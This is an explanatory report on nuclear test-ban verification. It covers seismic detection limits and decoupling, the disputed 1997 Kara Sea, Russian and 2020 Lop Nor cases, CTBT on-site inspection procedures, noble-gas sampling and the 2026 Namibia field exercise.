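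|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Likely | Practice with basic weapons physics | Safety tests, some checks on existing weapons and computer models |
| 1–100 tons | Depends strongly on location | Safety tests, work on simple fission weapons | Development of some very low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons–1 kiloton | Poor without concealment, better with it | Work on improved fission designs | Proof tests of small weapons, checks on some untested designs |
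| 1–10 kilotons | Unlikely | First steps towards more advanced weapons | Development of some new low-yield weapons |
| Above 10 kilotons | None | Eventual development of hydrogen bombs | New kinds of strategic weapon |

A safety test checks that a bomb will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off by accident. The United States ran 46 experiments for this purpose during the 1958–1961 testing moratorium. The largest released less nuclear energy than a hundredth of a pound of high explosive. No remote sensor could detect such an experiment if the tester contained it properly, and even on-site monitors might have trouble telling it from a legal one.

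The committee could not identify any significant advantage to a state from tests with yields below a ton. It thought such tests might help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons, since Soviet designers had used them more widely than American designers had, but would probably not give Russia new strategic capabilities.

Explosions between a ton and a kiloton are more troubling. The CTBTO's 500-tonne figure falls within this range, and decoupling could hide some tests that the network would otherwise detect. An experienced state could use such tests to check certain new designs. But the committee concluded that Russia and China would need several explosions of more than a kiloton before they could confidently deploy strategic weapons very different from those they had already tested, and that the completed network and American intelligence would probably detect those explosions.

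At the other extreme, a country with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium could build a simple fission bomb without testing at all, so a lower detection threshold would not stop it.

The chance of detection depends on the number of tests as well as their size. If a state has a 90 per cent chance of hiding one test, its chance of hiding all of them is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, for three tests and 35 per cent for ten. Developing a new weapon has usually taken several tests, but a state that wants to settle one technical question about an existing warhead may need only one.

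## Disputed events: the Kara Sea in 1997, Russia in 2019 and Lop Nor in 2020

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after the test-ban treaty opened for signature, seismometers in northern Europe recorded a small event, of about magnitude 3.3, near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. American intelligence had already noticed activity at the site that month, and officials in Washington suspected a secret nuclear test. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation, and newspapers soon reported the story.

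Seismologists then located the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. Russia would have had to drill into the seabed from a ship to explode a bomb there. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University compared the recordings with those of an earlier Soviet test and published their analysis in *Nature* that October. The shear waves were too strong for an explosion. A smaller shock also followed in about the same place roughly four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake.

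By November a panel of outside experts had told the CIA that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the site, though the panel did not say for certain that it was an earthquake. Both the event and the activity were real, but US officials had wrongly linked them. Outside scientists could correct the mistake within weeks because several stations had recorded the event and the data were openly available. They had much less data in the two later disputes.

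### Russia and tests too small to record

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, then director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with the zero-yield rule, which bans any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. When the audience pressed for details, Ashley said only that Russia was capable of running tests that would break this rule. Two weeks later the agency said that Russia had conducted tests that produced nuclear yield, but it gave no date, place or measurement.

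The State Department has repeated the accusation in its annual reports on arms-control compliance. Under President Biden, the public text omitted critical details, which were presumably in a classified annex, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The department suspended its concerns for 2020 because the pandemic might have curtailed Russia's activities. That reason would make more sense if the evidence was mainly activity by people and equipment at the site than if the United States was measuring explosions.

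Russia denied breaking its moratorium or the treaty, which it had ratified. A Russian official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* countered that the Americans "may well be bringing their test site in Nevada on high alert".

Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, note that people sometimes call the alleged Russian experiments hydronuclear tests. The plutonium in such a test becomes supercritical for a moment and then blows apart before much of it has split. Suppose one releases as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The formula for small explosions in hard rock then gives

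mb = 4.45 + log₁₀(0.000001) = −1.55

Seismologists who searched old recordings for weak signals near North Korea's test site could have found events only down to magnitude 1.39. An event of that size would have moved the ground almost 900 times as much as the small nuclear test considered here. Most of the shaking from such a test would come from the chemical explosive that squeezes the plutonium, and legal subcritical experiments also use such explosive.

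Radioactive gas is hardly more useful. Fission with the energy of a kilogram of TNT produces at most about 13 billion becquerels of Xe-133, which some power reactors leak in a day, and a sealed tunnel or steel vessel would hold most of it back. An American subcritical experiment releases ten million times less nuclear energy, about as much as 0.1 milligrams of TNT, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a Berlin research institute. But from abroad the two experiments would look alike, so the network's lack of detections is not evidence for or against Russia.

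### The accusation against China

American suspicions about Lop Nor, China's former test site in the western region of Xinjiang, also go back several years. Liang recounts that in August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. In its next report, the department cited excavation, possible preparations for year-round work and the use of explosive containment chambers, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the department also complained that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors on Chinese territory.

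The direct accusation came on 6 February 2026, the day after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests", one of them on 22 June 2020. In the speech, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he also said that China used decoupling to conceal its testing. He said China was preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", but did not apply that figure to the 2020 test.

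The CTBTO replied the same day. Its head, Robert Floyd, referred to reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes and said the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test explosion. More detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave a time and a magnitude for the event at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC, which Yeaw placed at Lop Nor, some 450 miles (about 720 kilometres) away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The station, the Makanchi array, is listed in the treaty as PS23 and belongs to the CTBTO's own network.

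In a second CTBTO statement later that day, Floyd said that at 09:18 UTC the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The CTBTO (2026) published coordinates for both and added that the events were far too small to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Floyd first reported no sign of an explosion and then announced two events, which critics could read as a reversal. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why he did this and suspects that American officials and the secretariat had been in contact between the two statements.

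The two statements are compatible. A 300-ton explosion in close contact with hard rock would have a magnitude of about 4, and the network recorded no such explosion that day. It did record two much weaker tremors, which nobody could classify. But the first statement was easy to misunderstand, and some analysts cited it as evidence that nothing had happened. Floyd also changed his wording, describing 500 tonnes on 6 February as what the network could detect and on 17 February as what it could identify. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) told the Geneva conference six days later that the network registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of all of them.

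China rejected the account. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. At the Geneva conference on 23 February, China's ambassador said the country had never done anything to violate the treaty, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Mukhatzhanova and Alvira point out that China did not comment on the seismic events themselves.

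### Two events, 59 kilometres apart

The CTBTO placed one event near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and the other near 41.08° N, 89.63° E. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, and a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so the distances are

north–south: 0.43 × 111 ≈ 48 km

east–west: 0.41 × 111 × cos 40.9° ≈ 34 km

straight line: √(48² + 34²) ≈ 59 km

One explosion and its after-effects would occur in one place, so if these positions are accurate, the events had different sources. If the events shared a source, at least one position is wrong by about 30 kilometres or more. Either way, the coordinates cannot show that anything happened in a particular tunnel.

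Large errors are to be expected. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found the signals at only one station, the one in Kazakhstan, according to Osugi. A single array can locate an event by taking the direction from the delays between its sensors and the distance from the gap between the arrivals of the P and S waves:

distance = (t_S − t_P) / (1/v_S − 1/v_P)

At typical speeds of 8 kilometres a second for P waves and 4.6 for S waves, an error of one second in timing the S wave changes the estimated distance by about 11 kilometres. At 720 kilometres, an error of two degrees in the bearing moves the estimated location sideways by 25 kilometres. These S waves were weak, which made them hard to time.

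Even so, according to Osugi, both published positions are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Yeaw put the event at the site, and SWP puts it directly underneath. American analysts may have better data or a better model of the rock the seismic waves passed through, but they have not published either. The CTBTO's coordinates alone support "near Lop Nor" only as a description of the region.

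### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The formula from Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, gives

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons

or about 5 tons, if the explosion was in close contact with the rock. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 40 to 70, the true yield would be about 220 to 380 tons. Other formulas give quite different answers.

| Formula for mb | Well coupled | Decoupled 20 times | Decoupled 40 times | Decoupled 70 times |
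|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y (Semipalatinsk) | 5 tons | 110 tons | 220 tons | 380 tons |
| 4.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y (Novaya Zemlya) | 10 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 4.45 + log₁₀ Y (small explosions, waves travel well) | 20 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons | 1,400 tons |
| 4.05 + log₁₀ Y (small explosions, waves weaken more) | 50 tons | 1,000 tons | 2,000 tons | 3,500 tons |

Published yield estimates for a well-coupled explosion vary about as widely. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, and its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR the yield was perhaps tens of tons. SWP attributes a figure of 10 tons to the State Department and wrote in August 2026 that nobody had conclusively verified it.

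The formulas are least reliable at this size. Seismologists derived the Semipalatinsk relation from much larger explosions, so applying it here extends the line far below most of the data. The choice of slope alone changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost four. The magnitude is uncertain too. If a reading from one station is off by 0.3, which would not be unusual, the estimated yield changes by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

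The decoupling factor matters still more, and sources disagree about whether the geology at Lop Nor suits decoupling. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and therefore suited to decoupling. Liang notes that China's tests there took place in granite or other rock, and the US National Research Council also counted Lop Nor among the sites without suitable salt. The disagreement probably arises because Lop Nor is the name of a dried-up salt lake, but a salt crust on a lake bed is very different from the thick underground salt in which the United States achieved its factor of 70. A range of 20 to 40 is better for a tunnel in hard rock.

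A cavity also takes a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that hiding about a kiloton would take a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so 300 tons would need a radius of about 13 metres, or around 10,000 cubic metres of excavated rock. China could certainly dig that much. If it used an ordinary tunnel instead, the signal would shrink by a factor of only 5 to 10, and the Semipalatinsk formula would give a true yield of about 27 to 54 tons.

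SWP argues that the larger figure, 200 to 400 tons, strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This argument is circular, since the figure already assumes that China was hiding something. Without that assumption, the seismogram indicates an explosion of a few tons to a few tens of tons, if it was an explosion at all.

### Was it an explosion?

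The best evidence for an explosion is the ratio of compressional (P) waves to shear (S) waves. NORSAR found that the P waves were strong relative to the S waves, as they would be in an explosion. Yeaw told the Geneva conference that comparison with past explosions and earthquakes made this a "probable explosion", a more careful phrase than the one Yeaw had used in Washington the week before.

NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test, and Dando told NPR that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence". NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. An earthquake sends out P and S waves unevenly, because the blocks of rock slide in a particular direction, so a station may happen to lie where the S waves are weak. Detecting this takes several stations in different directions.

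On 27 February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake close to the test site provided better data, with ground motion about 110 times that of the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its waves, recorded at stations across central Asia, resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. The Chinese tests available for comparison were larger still, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026).

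The 12-second interval has more than one possible explanation. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. SWP favours the first explanation and treats the double signal as further grounds for suspicion. But the collapse after North Korea's 2017 test took eight and a half minutes to begin, and a well-decoupled explosion should leave its cavity largely intact, since its signal is weak because the walls hold. The published positions of the two events are also 59 kilometres apart, which does not support a collapse. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion and did not account for the second event.

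If Yeaw is right that the signal came from one charge fired all at once, mine blasting is a less likely explanation, because mines do not normally blast that way. Kitov's work gives a sense of how common small seismic events are in the region. Knowing only the date, he searched the network's recordings of 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals that matched earlier events in an area of more than half a million square kilometres around Lop Nor. The software found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and most were in places with a history of activity, so Kitov attributed the majority to open-pit mines and other industry. No analyst had reviewed the events, and he did not single any out as a test.

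The IDC's reviewed bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, at 10:38 UTC with a magnitude of 3.87. Kitov thought it too strong to be confused with the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez found what must be the same event in the US Geological Survey's catalogue, at magnitude 4.1 and about 200 kilometres from the site, and also dismissed it. They found no other seismic event at Lop Nor in the public databases they searched. That is unsurprising for an event of magnitude 2.75, since the IDC's bulletin for the region seems complete only down to about magnitude 4.0.

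Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant activity or change. This is only weak evidence in China's favour, because an explosion of a few hundred tons deep in a mountain may not disturb the surface, workers could have dug the cavity before March, and the test could have taken place elsewhere on the site. Images from later years are more suggestive. They show three new tunnels and drilling rigs 30 metres tall, according to Science, and the imagery analyst Renny Babiarz believes that two shafts are "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield. SWP points out that there has been similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

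Even if the event was an explosion, it could have been chemical. Christopher Wright, the physicist who examined the North Korean traces of 2010, told *Science* that a few tons of ordinary explosive could have caused the signal. American scientists used more than that in their 2023 experiment in Nevada. Nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material from June 2020, though its absence would be only weak evidence against a small test in a sealed tunnel. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible, perhaps somewhat more likely than not, but none of it specifically indicates a nuclear one.

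### What "zero yield" allows

If China set off a very small nuclear explosion, its officials might conceivably believe they had kept their promise. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, told NPR that Russia and China may interpret the treaty as allowing small chain reactions as long as the explosion stays small.

Rodgers and Bermudez go further, writing that the treaty has no agreed definition at all. Liang disagrees, writing that all the negotiating parties shared the zero-yield understanding. The negotiating record supports Liang, since the nuclear powers that gave up their demand for small tests would hardly have needed to make that demand if the text already allowed such tests. China's denial also supports Liang, since the government has said that it conducted no test at all and has not claimed that a small one would be legal. DiNanno similarly argued that the Chinese military hid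 the explosions because it knew they violated China's commitments.

Even when countries agree on a rule, they can still dispute experiments close to the limit. Physicists can calculate beforehand whether a device should stay subcritical, but an experiment may not go as planned. The American safety test Coulomb-C unexpectedly yielded 500 tons in 1957. Rodgers and Bermudez mention a similar accident as one possible explanation for the 2020 event at Lop Nor.

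They propose that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a common definition and visit one another's test sites. If the United States insists on testing, they would accept an agreement that allowed very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, with monitoring. That limit would be easier to verify than a complete ban, but it would legalise tests large enough to help an experienced nuclear power with new designs. China has conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so China would probably learn more from each new one.

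Better notification would not have settled the 2020 case. Osugi suggests that China could have avoided suspicion by announcing large chemical explosions in advance, as the treaty encourages for those above 300 tonnes. But a chemical explosion of only a few tons, far below that threshold, would have been enough to cause these signals.

### Secret evidence and the American plan to test

The accusation came after President Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, soon said the tests would not include nuclear explosions. In February 2026 Yeaw said that testing on an equal basis meant responding to a standard China and Russia had already set, not returning to giant explosions in the atmosphere. If that standard is small supercritical tests, as Washington alleges, an equal response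 would be hard to reconcile with Wright's statement and would break the zero-yield rule that Washington accuses both countries of breaking.

According to SWP, the American moratorium allows a return to testing if another state tests, so the allegations against China and Russia might serve as a legal justification. This lends some support to China's complaint that they are a pretext. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) reports that officials in the first Trump administration were already debating a test in 2020 as a way to pressure Moscow and Beijing. The allegations could still be true despite such a motive, and the Biden administration, which supported the moratorium, also reported concerns about both countries.

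How strongly the tremor supports the claim of a Chinese test depends on how American analysts picked out 22 June 2020. Kitov's 30 events in three days average about ten a day, so the chance that at least one falls in a given minute is under 1 per cent. If analysts had learned the day and minute from an intercepted message before anyone looked at the seismogram, a tremor in that minute would be strong confirmation. But if they searched years of recordings for anything that resembled an explosion, they would have found something whether or not China had tested. If those recordings contained 1,000 small earthquakes and the method misclassified one in a hundred, about ten would look like explosions.

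The United States has not disclosed which of these happened. A former senior official told CNN that information about the 2020 test had been declassified, according to KRDO, but the public has seen little beyond the seismic details. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was other intelligence. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that US agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests in recent years, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. If so, the agencies may have evidence from several occasions, which would be more convincing than one weak tremor.

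People outside the US government therefore have to decide how far to trust its claim. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace takes it seriously, partly because secret analysis may support it and partly because Lop Nor has been so active. SWP urges Germany to seriously consider that the charge is true, and holds it against China that Beijing has not offered a convincing alternative explanation. That seems too harsh on the seismic question, since China is secretive about its nuclear programme whether or not it has anything to hide. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expect the Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, not to criticise China based on American claims. Yeaw conceded in Geneva that some governments might not fully trust US assessments.

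China could do more than anyone to settle the matter. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers, mostly closed to foreigners. Stations nearer to Lop Nor would probably have recorded both events clearly enough to determine their locations and depths. Paul Richards, who helped clear Russia of suspicion in 1997, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets" and proposed encouraging China to point outsiders to the relevant records.

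## On-site inspection and the 2026 exercise in Namibia

Nobody could prove from seismic records alone, even China's own, whether the tremors of June 2020 came from a nuclear explosion. Somebody would have to visit the site. Inspectors there can sample gas before the wind dilutes it, record tremors too weak for distant stations to detect, and enter tunnels. In a 2025 press release on Scoop, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, said that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground". But no state can request an inspection until the treaty is in force.

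### From a request to a team in the field

The rules for inspections are set out in the treaty and its protocol, which are published in a CTBTO booklet (2023). Any state party may request an inspection on the territory of any other, or in a place outside every state's control, such as the high seas. The requesting state must give the estimated position, depth and time of the suspected explosion, with margins of error, and mark the proposed search area on a map. The area cannot exceed 1,000 square kilometres or measure more than 50 kilometres across in any direction.

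A state may base its request for an inspection on data from the international network, technical information from its own satellites and sensors, or both. An informant's report would not be enough on its own. The state must also hand over all the data behind its request, which might deter a government whose best evidence is secret.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The CTBTO's head passes it to the accused state |
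| 72 hours after the CTBTO asks for an explanation | The accused state replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors reach the country |
| 72 hours after they arrive | They start work in the search area |
| 25 days after approval | They send the Council a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | They finish, unless the Council grants up to 70 more days |

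The Executive Council will have 51 members, and at least 30 must vote for an inspection, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accusing state and the accused state may join the discussion but not vote. The inspection continues after the progress report unless a majority of all Council members votes to stop it. Drilling and extra time each need a majority in favour. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accusing state for the preparations and suspend that state's right to make further requests.

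The team may have up to 40 people in the country at once, not counting extra staff for drilling. No team member may come from the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state may propose an observer. The accused state can refuse the observer, but the inspection report must record the refusal. Inspectors report only facts, and the Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty.

### What the inspected state may shield

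A test site contains secrets unrelated to illegal explosions, so the treaty lets the host cover equipment and limit what the inspectors measure. For example, the host may allow a radiation detector to show only whether certain isotopes are present. Inspectors may not enter buildings until the inspection passes its 25-day review, except to walk through one to reach a mine or cavern.

The host may also close off up to 50 square kilometres, in separate sites of at most four square kilometres each. That is only 5 per cent of the largest permitted area, but it could include the ground above a test. North Korea's last five tests all took place within a kilometre of one another, so a single closed site could cover them all.

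Inspectors may place instruments up to the edge of a closed site and look into its open areas. If they show that they cannot do their work from outside, the host must let a few of them in, on terms the two sides negotiate. But the protocol gives the host the final decision on any access. A host that restricts access must try to demonstrate its compliance another way, and the inspection report describes how much access it gave. A government that closed the one valley where tremors were occurring would look guilty, but the inspectors would still have no samples from that valley.

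### Narrowing the search

The team can begin with a flight over the area to look for new roads, heaps of excavated rock, cables and cracked or sunken ground. The flight may last up to 12 hours in total, and the team may use only binoculars, cameras and location-finding equipment. At 150 kilometres an hour, the aircraft would cover 1,800 kilometres in that time, so the team would have to scan a strip about 560 metres wide to see the whole 1,000-square-kilometre area once. Further flights with radiation detectors, infrared cameras or magnetic sensors need the host's consent.

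Meanwhile, other inspectors set out portable seismometers. Rock damaged by an explosion settles for weeks, and pieces of the cavity roof may fall, both of which cause tiny tremors. Fifty stations spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres would be about 4.5 kilometres apart, so hardly any tremor would start more than about three kilometres from the nearest station. If these aftershocks die away as most earthquake aftershocks do, roughly as many occur between the first and tenth days as between the tenth and hundredth, so a team that arrives late has far fewer to record each day.

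A radiation survey can then narrow the search. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a good detector can distinguish fission products from the natural uranium in the ground. But if the rock has sealed in the radioactive material from the explosion, the survey may find nothing unusual at the surface.

The next step is to sample gas from the soil. According to *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures*, gas from a contained explosion seeps out over a broad area, so inspectors don't need to find the exact point above the bomb. Gas may escape even through very tight rock. *Gas transport across the low-permeability containment zone of an underground nuclear explosion* (Carrigan, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports strong evidence that tracer gas reached the surface at the site of a well-contained nuclear test in a Nevada tunnel, through almost invisible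 cracks, when air pressure was low.

A xenon sample takes about 2,000 litres of gas, according to Carrigan and colleagues' 2016 study of a Nevada test cavity. In rock with 10 per cent pore space, that is all the gas in 20 cubic metres of ground. Pumping out so much can draw in air from above, which dilutes the sample and may add xenon from reactors. Sampling works best when the air pressure is falling.

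Radon, a natural radioactive gas, may show inspectors where to sample. When the same researchers pumped air into the old cavity, radon in the soil rose to 10 to 15 times its later level. Radon is easy to measure, and a patch of unusually high radon could reveal that something underground is pushing gas upwards. However, this evidence comes from one site with deep vertical cracks.

### Why argon-37 matters

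Xenon can also come from a reactor or an isotope factory, but argon-37 is more specific to an explosion underground. A nuclear bomb releases a burst of neutrons, roughly 10²³ per kiloton, and some of them strike calcium in the surrounding rock:

⁴⁰Ca + n → ³⁷Ar + ⁴He

When a calcium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it ejects a helium nucleus and becomes argon-37. Chemical explosives release no neutrons, so they cannot produce argon-37 this way. Argon is a noble gas like xenon, so it can also escape through cracks.

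Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days. *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* (Aalseth, Day and colleagues, 2010) says that more than 50 days after an explosion, the argon-37 signal should be stronger than that of radioxenon. The table shows how much of each isotope remains, excluding the xenon that decaying iodine adds in the first weeks.

| Time since explosion | Xe-133 | Xe-131m | Argon-37 |
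|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16% | 44% | 76% |
| 60 days | 1 part in 2,800 | 3% | 30% |
| 6 months | 1 part in 20 billion | 1 part in 38,000 | 3% |
| 1 year | practically none | 1 part in 2 billion | 1 part in 1,400 |

Argon-37 is hard to measure because its decay deposits only about 2.8 kiloelectronvolts in the detector. Aalseth and colleagues built a counter from very pure copper, surrounded it with lead and added panels to identify cosmic rays, which cut the background about sixteenfold. They calculated that it could detect 45 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air in ten hours, using a 54-litre sample.

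A much better counter would not help inspectors much, because cosmic rays also make argon-37 in ordinary soil, at 10 to 100 millibecquerels per cubic metre, and a suspicious sample has to stand out from that background. Gas from close to an explosion would do so easily. After Gasbuggy, a 27-kiloton American test, gas from a well near the cavity initially contained 75 to 200 million becquerels of argon-37 per cubic metre. Decay alone would reduce that to the top of the natural range in about three years. Gas near the surface is far more dilute and would reach natural levels much sooner.

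Reactors also release some argon-37, but *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* treats this mainly as a problem for adding argon-37 monitoring to the worldwide network. A distant reactor would be a much less likely source of argon-37 in soil gas from a remote test site.

### Geophysical surveys and drilling

After the 25-day review, inspectors may use radar, magnetic and electrical measurements, gravity surveys and artificial seismic waves to look for cavities, rubble and buried metal. These methods work best once other evidence has narrowed the search to a small area.

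Gravity measurements show why. If a cavity at depth h has removed a mass M of rock, gravity directly above it is weaker by

Δg = GM / h²

where G is the gravitational constant. A cavity 13 metres in radius, about the size needed to muffle a 300-ton explosion, removes some 25,000 tonnes of granite. If it is 300 metres down, gravity at the surface falls by only two parts in a billion, and good field instruments can resolve about five. At 100 metres the effect would be nine times as large and probably measurable, if the team had mapped the terrain accurately. A tall column of rubble above a collapsed cavity would also be easier to find.

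As a last step, the team may ask to drill for radioactive debris. A sample of melted rock containing fresh fission products would be very hard to explain without a nuclear explosion, but the drill has to hit a target perhaps a few tens of metres wide, hundreds of metres down. If inspectors can't analyse a sample on site, they must send it to at least two laboratories for analysis.

### The exercise in Namibia

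The CTBTO cannot test any of this in a real inspection, so it stages large exercises. The third exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo Region, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The CTBTO brought about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air, and the team set up its base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. The organisation had once planned to hold the exercise in Sri Lanka.

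Floyd told Kommersant in November that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, had taken part. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the states that had requested the inspection. An international group had written the scenario and hidden physical evidence in the desert. Floyd called the result very realistic and said nobody could foresee everything by planning on paper.

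The search covered about 900 square kilometres (Hartman, 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes dry riverbeds, rocky ground, uranium-rich soil and several mining sites, including the Rössing uranium mine. Natural radioactivity and ordinary excavation could therefore easily mislead inspectors looking for signs of a secret test.

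The organisers used no explosives or nuclear material and supplied artificial data instead. Summers and Bramnik write in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* that the organisers had also planned to send the team unexpected information to speed up, disrupt or redirect its work. This kind of exercise is a good test of whether inspectors choose sensible places to sample, protect their evidence and cope with an uncooperative host, but it can't show how much gas would escape from a real nuclear test.

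The previous exercise on this scale was in Jordan in 2014, and the first was in Kazakhstan in 2008. Summers and Bramnik, who work for the CTBTO, compared the methods used in those exercises with what they expected to have in Namibia.

| Method | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock recording | 30 stations | 50 stations | Available, with data sent by radio or other links |
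| Xenon measurement | Not used | Used at least partly, with member states' help | Available |
| Argon-37 measurement | Demonstration only | Used at least partly, with member states' help | Laboratory analysis; field equipment still in development |
| Infrared and similar imaging | Not used | Used at least partly | Available |
| Artificial seismic waves | Not used | Used partly | Available through a contractor |
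| Gravity survey | Not used | Used | Available |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | Concept only |

The methods had clearly improved since 2014, but two of the most important were still incomplete. Argon-37 is the best gas to look for in a late inspection, but sending samples to a laboratory takes time. Drilling, which could give the firmest proof, was still only planned. The CTBTO does not appear to have published an evaluation of the exercise by early December 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the team did.

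According to Scoop, a smaller rehearsal in Hungary in 2024 involved more than 130 people from 42 countries, 40 of them playing inspectors. The CTBTO can therefore assemble a team of the size the treaty allows, at least when it has months to prepare. A real team would have to reach the country within six days.

### What inspectors could have found at Lop Nor

If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, with China and the United States as parties, the United States could have requested an inspection on 6 July, two weeks after the alleged test. The Council would then have voted by 10 July, and inspectors would have started work by 15 July, 23 days after the event.

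Choosing the area would have been difficult. The CTBTO's positions for the two tremors are 59 kilometres apart, too far for one inspection area to cover both, and China would not have had to accept two inspections at once. Neither position is near the test site, so Washington would have had to use its own data to persuade 30 Council members to search the site. If the only evidence was the weak seismic signal that is now public, the vote could easily have failed.

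If the Council had approved the right area, an inspection would have had a fair chance of detecting a test of a few hundred tons. On 15 July, about 5 per cent of the xenon-133 and 63 per cent of the argon-37 would have remained. For a 300-ton explosion, the remaining xenon-133 would have measured up to about 190 trillion becquerels. The main difficulty would have been finding where the gas was escaping. With the full extension, inspectors could have stayed until 17 November, when 5 per cent of the argon-37 would have remained.

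An inspection could also have helped clear China. If portable seismometers had recorded aftershocks several kilometres down, an earthquake would have been the obvious explanation. A freshly damaged tunnel with chemical residue and no unusual xenon or argon would have supported a conventional explosion. Finding nothing would have been weaker evidence, since the inspectors might have searched the wrong place.

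Inspectors would have been much less likely to detect a test equivalent to a kilogram of TNT in a sealed steel vessel, and China could have restricted access to the vessel as secret equipment.

Six years later, the xenon and argon-37 are gone, and few aftershocks, if any, would remain. A tunnel or cavity might survive, but it would not show what had exploded there. Inspectors would need debris from underground, and would have to distinguish it from debris left by China's earlier tests, the last of which was in 1996. Ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year, could help. About one part in 60 remains after six years, compared with about one part in 700 million after 30 years. A good sample could therefore reveal a recent test, if inspectors knew where to drill.

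Even if the treaty entered into force now, it would probably not allow an inspection of China's alleged 2020 test. The treaty limits inspections to explosions carried out "in violation of Article I", its basic ban, and China was not yet bound by that article in 2020.

### Visits outside the treaty

Governments could still invite one another to their test sites. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that President Trump or senior American officials propose reciprocal visits to Novaya Zemlya, Lop Nor and the Nevada site. They say even limited visits could provide some reassurance. American and Soviet scientists made such visits in 1988, when they measured nuclear tests at each other's sites to compare ways of estimating yield.

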